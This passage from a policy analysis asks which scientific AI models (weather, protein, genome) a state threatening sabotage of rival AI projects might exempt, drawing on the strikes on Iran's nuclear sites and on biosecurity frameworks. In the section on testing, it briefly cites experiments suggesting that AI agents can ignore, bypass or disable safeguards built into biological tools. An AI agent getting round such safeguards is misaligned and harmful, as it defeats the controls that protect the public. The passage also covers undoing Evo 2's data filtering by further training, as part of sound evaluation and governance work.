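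No inspection could answer that argument, because inspectors can measure uranium or examine an AI project's training data, but they cannot make a hostile government trustworthy. A deterring state will respect an exemption only while it believes the declared purpose, and its belief may depend more on who declares it than on what inspectors find. For example, the same rival could treat American and Chinese laboratories very differently even if they ran identical weather models.

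International bodies responded more weakly than they had in 1981. Grossi reminded the Security Council of earlier IAEA resolutions, under which any attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates international law. That wording lets an attacker deny that a facility qualifies. The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reports that Iran asked the UN to condemn the strikes and cited the Osirak resolution. The Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn them.

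Iran and five other countries then drafted a resolution for the IAEA's annual conference, but they withdrew it that September, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities*. Iran's ambassador said many countries had reported severe American pressure to vote against it. The dispute also contributed to the failure of the NPT's review conference in May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions, while Iran objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks.

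### What the strikes did to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspectors. Actual attacks had the opposite effect in Iran, which suspended cooperation and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran had agreed to a process for their return, but cancelled it after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution in November 2025.

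A new American and Israeli campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The United States (2026) again told the Security Council by letter that it had exhausted peaceful measures. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council. The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the move (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

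The agency now knows much less than before the first strike. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month but have not been able to since June 2025. They had also planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

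Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. It also worries about leaks, since the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme. This may be partly an excuse, but the same concern would apply to AI. A register of exempt datacenters, with their locations and power supplies, would serve as a list of targets if the exemption broke down.

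Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so it does much less to help Iran build a bomb than an enrichment plant does. An attack on a working reactor could also spread radiation around the Gulf. Bushehr's survival suggests that a facility's function can sometimes protect it even when its owner is not trusted, although the danger of fallout makes it hard to know how much the function mattered. Bombing a weather centre would release no radiation, so only the centre's harmlessness could protect it.

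Meanwhile, the political basis for inspections is weakening. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian lawmakers are discussing whether to leave the NPT.

Force does not always end inspections. Iraq accepted far more intrusive inspections after its defeat in 1991, and Iran agreed to the 2015 deal under heavy sanctions. But both states could expect some relief if they cooperated. Iran now has little reason to expect that, since attackers have struck it twice during or after negotiations.

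If a state responded to sabotage by expelling inspectors, an AI deterrence regime could lose track of its targets in the same way. Hidden chips would fall behind newer ones within a few years, unlike hidden uranium, which stays dangerous indefinitely. But copied model weights do not decay, and they fit on a few disks.

### A promise that has held

India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations has lasted. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, and neither is known to have struck a listed site, even when they fought in 1999 and in May 2025. The agreement may not have caused this restraint, since each side also had reason to fear retaliation in kind and fallout drifting back across the border.

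The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities covers reactors and enrichment plants whether or not their purpose is peaceful, so neither country has to trust what the other says about that purpose. Both could accept this because neither was using the threat of attack to stop the other's nuclear programme. A state that threatens sabotage to prevent superintelligence could not promise to spare every datacenter on a rival's list without asking what each one was for.

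## Which rule for exemption would sort the hard cases best?

A state that will not spare every datacenter needs a rule for which AI systems to spare. It could exempt them by scientific field, by training size, by type of data and output, by tested capability, or by declared purpose if the owner lets inspectors check its conduct. Nobody seems to have proposed any of these as a rule for sabotage. But researchers have debated most of them as ways to decide which models to regulate or who may use a biological model, and many of their arguments also apply to sabotage.

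### Arguments for and against each rule

An exemption by field would list subjects such as weather, materials and biology. Such a list is easy to announce, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does something similar when it names medical technology as a possible exception. But one field can contain very different risks. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts biological tools into four risk levels, and an exemption for biology would cover all four. The paper's example for the lowest level is a model that predicts whether proteins will interact. The second-level example is a broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in the laboratory. The third-level example redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades immunity. The highest-level example learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and its developers checked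 it with new experiments.

Training size has a longer record because laws already use it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that training computation gives regulators an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Beyond Training* (2026) also treat it as a first screen. A deterring state would use it to choose targets for sabotage, so it would need a more accurate measure than regulators need for screening.

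Supporters of size limits also disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a limit. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and only the lowest would prohibit training another model with as much compute as Evo 2.

In biology, training compute may be a poor guide to danger. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, compares two protein models. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins not found in nature, took 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP to train. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took 1.38 × 10^23, about 645 times as much, although Rivera thinks designing new proteins could be the more hazardous ability. Rivera's figure for AlphaFold 3 is above the 10^23 reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order, but Epoch AI's estimate is less than a third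 as large and falls below it. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats how well compute predicts the risk of such tools as an open question.

The main defence of sorting by data comes from Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They argue that a model's abilities depend closely on what it learned from, and that data may be easier to control than computing power or code. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

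- Level 0 is the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- Level 2 covers data on traits such as which hosts an animal virus can infect.
- Level 3 covers data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity.
- Level 4 covers changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form.

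Controls would tighten at each level. For especially sensitive data, researchers would run their code at a secure computing centre instead of downloading the data. Officials would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses. They assume that a model needs data on how viruses behave, not just their sequences, to gain the most worrying abilities. The levels would need revision if models learned to generalize from sequences alone, and some models already predict viral fitness that way. Rivera adds that filtering data works only if the developer also controls the finished model. Soon after the first Evo model was released, other researchers trained it on the kind of virus that had been excluded from its training data.

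Rivera would rather set thresholds by tested capability, and so would Scher and colleagues if anyone could predict a model's abilities before training. Of the five criteria, capability is the closest to what a rival fears. However, few tests exist for biological tools, and even a good test can't be run until a model is partly trained.

Managed access applies the last rule, which combines purpose with inspection, on a small scale. At the highest risk level, Carter and Butchello would give the full model only to users with a specific project that requires it. The provider would check grant documents or contact someone else at the user's institution. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to tier access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine by the risk of each tool or dataset. Rivera considers managed access premature for current tools, because experts have not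 agreed on which threats it should prevent and most academic groups could not afford to run it. NTI, which published Carter and Butchello's framework, has not yet produced clearly defined risk tiers. Governments are also harder to check than individual users, as the Soviet biological programme showed.

### Six cases

The table below applies the rules to six cases. The cases, sensible outcomes and marks are this reference's own analysis. "Too lenient" means a rule would exempt something dangerous, and "too strict" means it would leave something harmless under threat. The field rule exempts all natural sciences, and the size rule uses the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The data rule exempts models that avoid restricted pathogen data and do not produce general language or code. The marks assume the deterring state knows the facts each rule depends on.

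| Case | Sensible outcome | Field | Training size | Data and output | Tested capability | Purpose, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Spare | Right | Right | Depends | Right | Right |
| Global weather model | Spare | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Genome-design model of Evo 2's size | Spare, with safeguards | Too lenient | Too strict | Right | Depends | Too lenient |
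| Materials model trained on a national supercomputer | Spare | Right | Right | Right | Right | Depends |
| Cell-biology model adapted from a general language model | Spare the adaptation | Right | Depends | Too strict | Right | Right |
| General model that runs experiments through narrow tools | No scientific exemption | Too lenient | Depends | Right | Depends | Too lenient |

All of the rules would exempt the weather model, so a state that cared only about sparing weather forecasting could choose whichever rule was easiest to explain.

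The genome model is a much better test of the rules. The field rule would exempt it even if its developers had trained it on every known human virus. The inspection rule might do the same, since an honest, transparent developer can still publish a model that terrorists misuse. The size rule would exempt RFdiffusion but not the genome model, because the genome model is large. Sabotage would do little to keep either tool from terrorists. The data rule would exempt Evo 2 in its filtered form but not a version trained on human viruses, which seems about right.

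Even so, someone else's experiment can raise a model's proper level after training, without any change to its weights. Evo 2 resembles Carter and Butchello's example of a second-level tool. But King and colleagues have made working phages from Evo 2's designs, and under the framework, laboratory validation of novel designs is a reason for a higher level.

The data rule handles the cell-biology model, C2S-Scale, poorly. It would leave C2S-Scale under threat for being a language model, although the extra training took only about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per pass. Under the size rule, the result depends on whether the base model's training counts. Google trained that base model, Gemma 2, on 13 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so including it would put a modest university project over the limit. A capability test avoids this problem because testers can compare the adapted model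 with the original. If the adapted model is no better at anything rivals fear, the adaptation has added no danger.

In the last case, the experiments are real science and the owner may be honest, so both the field rule and the inspection rule would exempt a general-purpose model that might also do AI research. Without a scientific exemption, the model would remain under whatever rule applied to general-purpose models, so refusing the exemption would not in itself make it a target. The size rule would catch the largest of these models but miss one as small as gpt-oss-20b. Test results would depend on what the testers examine. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent and a biological tool together may have abilities that are not apparent in either alone.

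Two other marks depend on details. The public database of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from includes viral proteins, which belong to Level 1, so a data rule that exempted only Level 0 would leave AlphaFold open to threats of sabotage. Even a harmless materials model at a nuclear weapons laboratory would fail the inspection rule if the laboratory refused to admit foreigners.

Tested capability sorts the hard cases best because it makes no outright mistake, but its results come late. The data rule makes one mistake, by being too strict, but inspectors can apply it before training starts, so the two work better together than either does alone. Only a test aimed at AI research would reliably exclude a small, narrow AI research tool such as AlphaTensor from the exemption. The data rule and the rules based on field, size and purpose could miss it because it is small, works on numbers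 and has a respectable mathematical purpose.

### Testing a model that cannot answer questions

Developers test a language model for dangerous knowledge by asking it questions, or by comparing how well people do a task with and without its help. A genome model cannot read questions, so testers can measure only how good its predictions and designs are. It also cannot refuse requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that such models have no notion of a user's intent, so safety depends mostly on outside controls.

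Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built a test of this kind. The team included Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the MAIM paper. Their first measurement is perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts real genomes of viruses that infect people. For a genome of L letters,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each letter that actually came next. A model that guessed at random among the four DNA letters would score 4, and a perfect one would score 1.

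The second measurement compares the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the third, the team used a simple statistical method to test whether the network's internal values could predict a virus's virulence, since a model may hold information that does not appear in its ordinary output.

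Wei and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. As released, it was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, as its developers intended. A little further training raised its rank correlation from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The filter was fairly easy to undo, although 0.16 is a low score. Further training on some viruses also improved the model's predictions for their close relatives, but much less for distant ones. Even without further training, the model's internal values contained useful information.

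A tester who examined only the released genome model would have passed it too easily. For a model with public weights, the test has to include the kind of further training a malicious user might attempt, so the table lists the genome model's verdict under the capability rule as "depends".

It is also hard to say what score should count as dangerous. Rivera notes that rank correlations are difficult to translate into risk. Better tests might measure whether a tool helps a non-expert design something hazardous, or use harmless molecules as stand-ins. But the inputs and outputs of biological tools vary so much that one test will seldom suit many of them. *GENEB* (2026), which compares 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, warns that overall scores hide large differences between types of task. An inspector therefore could not conclude from a mediocre average that a model performed poorly on tasks involving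 viruses.

Weather models are easier because the form of their output settles most of the question.

Agents are the hardest to test because the results depend on which tools they can use. RAND has evaluated seven language-model agents on choosing biological tools and on operating two of them, one of which was ESM3. Safeguards inside the tools may not be enough, since agents can ignore, bypass or disable them, according to experiments cited by the Frontier Model Forum that suggest this behavior. Agents might also reproduce part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in a discussion of AI and biology repeatedly said that testing of frontier models lags behind their development.

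### How the rules age

A size limit goes out of date as algorithms improve, since developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. Suppose that the requirement falls by a factor of r each year and that officials lower the limit to match. The time before a limit T reaches a model that took C operations is

t = ln(T / C) / ln(r)

With T at 10^24 and C at 4.0 × 10^22, the figure for Pangu-Weather, the time until the model is over the limit depends heavily on r. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, which gives 2.9 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6, which gives 4.6 to 1.8 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates as high as 60, which would put the model over the limit in less than ten months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls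 its own method quite unreliable.

These estimates come mostly from general-purpose models, and nobody has shown that biology or weather models improve at the same rate. But if officials kept the limit unchanged, developers could eventually train a dangerous general-purpose model below it. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train one.

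Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the existing thresholds covers the computation a model uses when it runs, although more of this computation often lets a model solve harder problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent of the original training computation, and that developers can cheaply train a small model on a stronger one's outputs. It cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted".

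A data rule should go out of date more slowly, because a better algorithm does not add pathogen data to a dataset that lacks it. The rule would fail if models learned to infer dangerous properties from permitted data, a possibility Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. A capability threshold can stay the same while algorithms change, but the tests used to measure capability need regular replacement. RAND describes existing assessments of biological tools as mostly static, and is building its observatory to update them continuously. In principle, the inspection rule lasts longest, since a peaceful purpose means the same thing in ten years, but in practice inspectors would have to learn to recognize new methods.

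An exemption by field could become more dangerous even if its wording stays the same. If chemists hand more of their work to general-purpose agents, an exemption for chemistry will cover more general-purpose AI every year.

### A combined rule

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) combined these criteria when it proposed oversight for biological models trained with a very large amount of computation and for smaller ones trained on especially sensitive data. The following rule for exemption from sabotage is this reference's own analysis, and no state or source has proposed it.

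1. A model qualifies if it learned only from scientific data and its output stays within its field, such as a map of winds or a crystal structure. Tools for designing or improving AI do not qualify, whatever their data, and neither do models that search for a rival's nuclear forces.
2. A scientific model adapted from a general-purpose one qualifies if tests find it no better than the original at AI research or other abilities on an agreed list. The exemption covers only the adaptation.
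3. A biological model must also avoid the restricted levels of pathogen data or stay under managed access. Before publishing its weights, the developer has it tested, including after further training and in combination with the best available agents.
4. Sites with up to about 2,000 advanced chips only declare their projects. Larger sites let inspectors examine training data and saved copies of models, but not take any data away.
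5. States review the terms every twelve months. If they cannot agree on new ones, finished models stay exempt, but new training runs at the larger sites have to wait.
6. A state may withdraw the exemption if the owner secretly trains a general-purpose model, refuses an agreed inspection, or uses the system for AI research or a weapons programme. It first presents its evidence and gives the owner fourteen days to answer.

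Under this rule, the protein predictor and the weather model would qualify fairly easily. Evo 2 would qualify because its data was filtered, though a successor would face stricter tests before release. The materials model would also qualify, but the operators of a machine as large as Solstice would have to admit inspectors. C2S-Scale would qualify based on the comparison with Gemma 2. The general-purpose agent would not qualify, although the narrow tools it used would keep their exemptions.

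The number of chips determines only how closely inspectors look, so an outdated threshold would do less harm than if it set a ban. The choice of 2,000 chips is still a judgment call. A centre of that size would need about 20 years to repeat Grok 4's training with today's methods, but only about two if better algorithms cut the work tenfold. That possibility is the main reason to review the threshold every year. A five-year interval, like the one between NPT reviews, would be far too long.

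The fourteen-day period is also a compromise. Solstice could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months, so a longer delay would give a cheater time to finish much of a training run that size. A shorter one would leave an innocent laboratory little time to produce its records. Withdrawal would only end the promise of protection, without declaring the project a threat.

It is harder to decide whether a bid for superintelligence at one site should end the exemption for the whole country. The rule above would withdraw protection only from sites that the state could divert to the bid. This gives up some deterrence to keep harmless projects out of the conflict.

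The most serious objection to the rule is that it needs cooperation that a deterrence regime may not have. If rivals could agree on data levels, tests and inspectors, they might also be able to agree on limits for frontier projects, and then they would have less need to threaten sabotage. Without agreement, each would interpret the rule alone. A government that wanted to attack could use a disputed test or a late declaration as a pretext, and every added condition would give it another. International inspections did not stop Israel from bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

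This objection is largely right about large sites but weaker for small ones. A rival needs little help to see that a weather centre with 128 chips is not building a superintelligence, because it can estimate the centre's size from its power supply and, if the weights are public, run the model itself. Without inspectors, the rule would still protect most weather, protein-structure and materials models, but not the largest genome projects or scientists who share a machine like Solstice, where a rival has the most reason to be suspicious.
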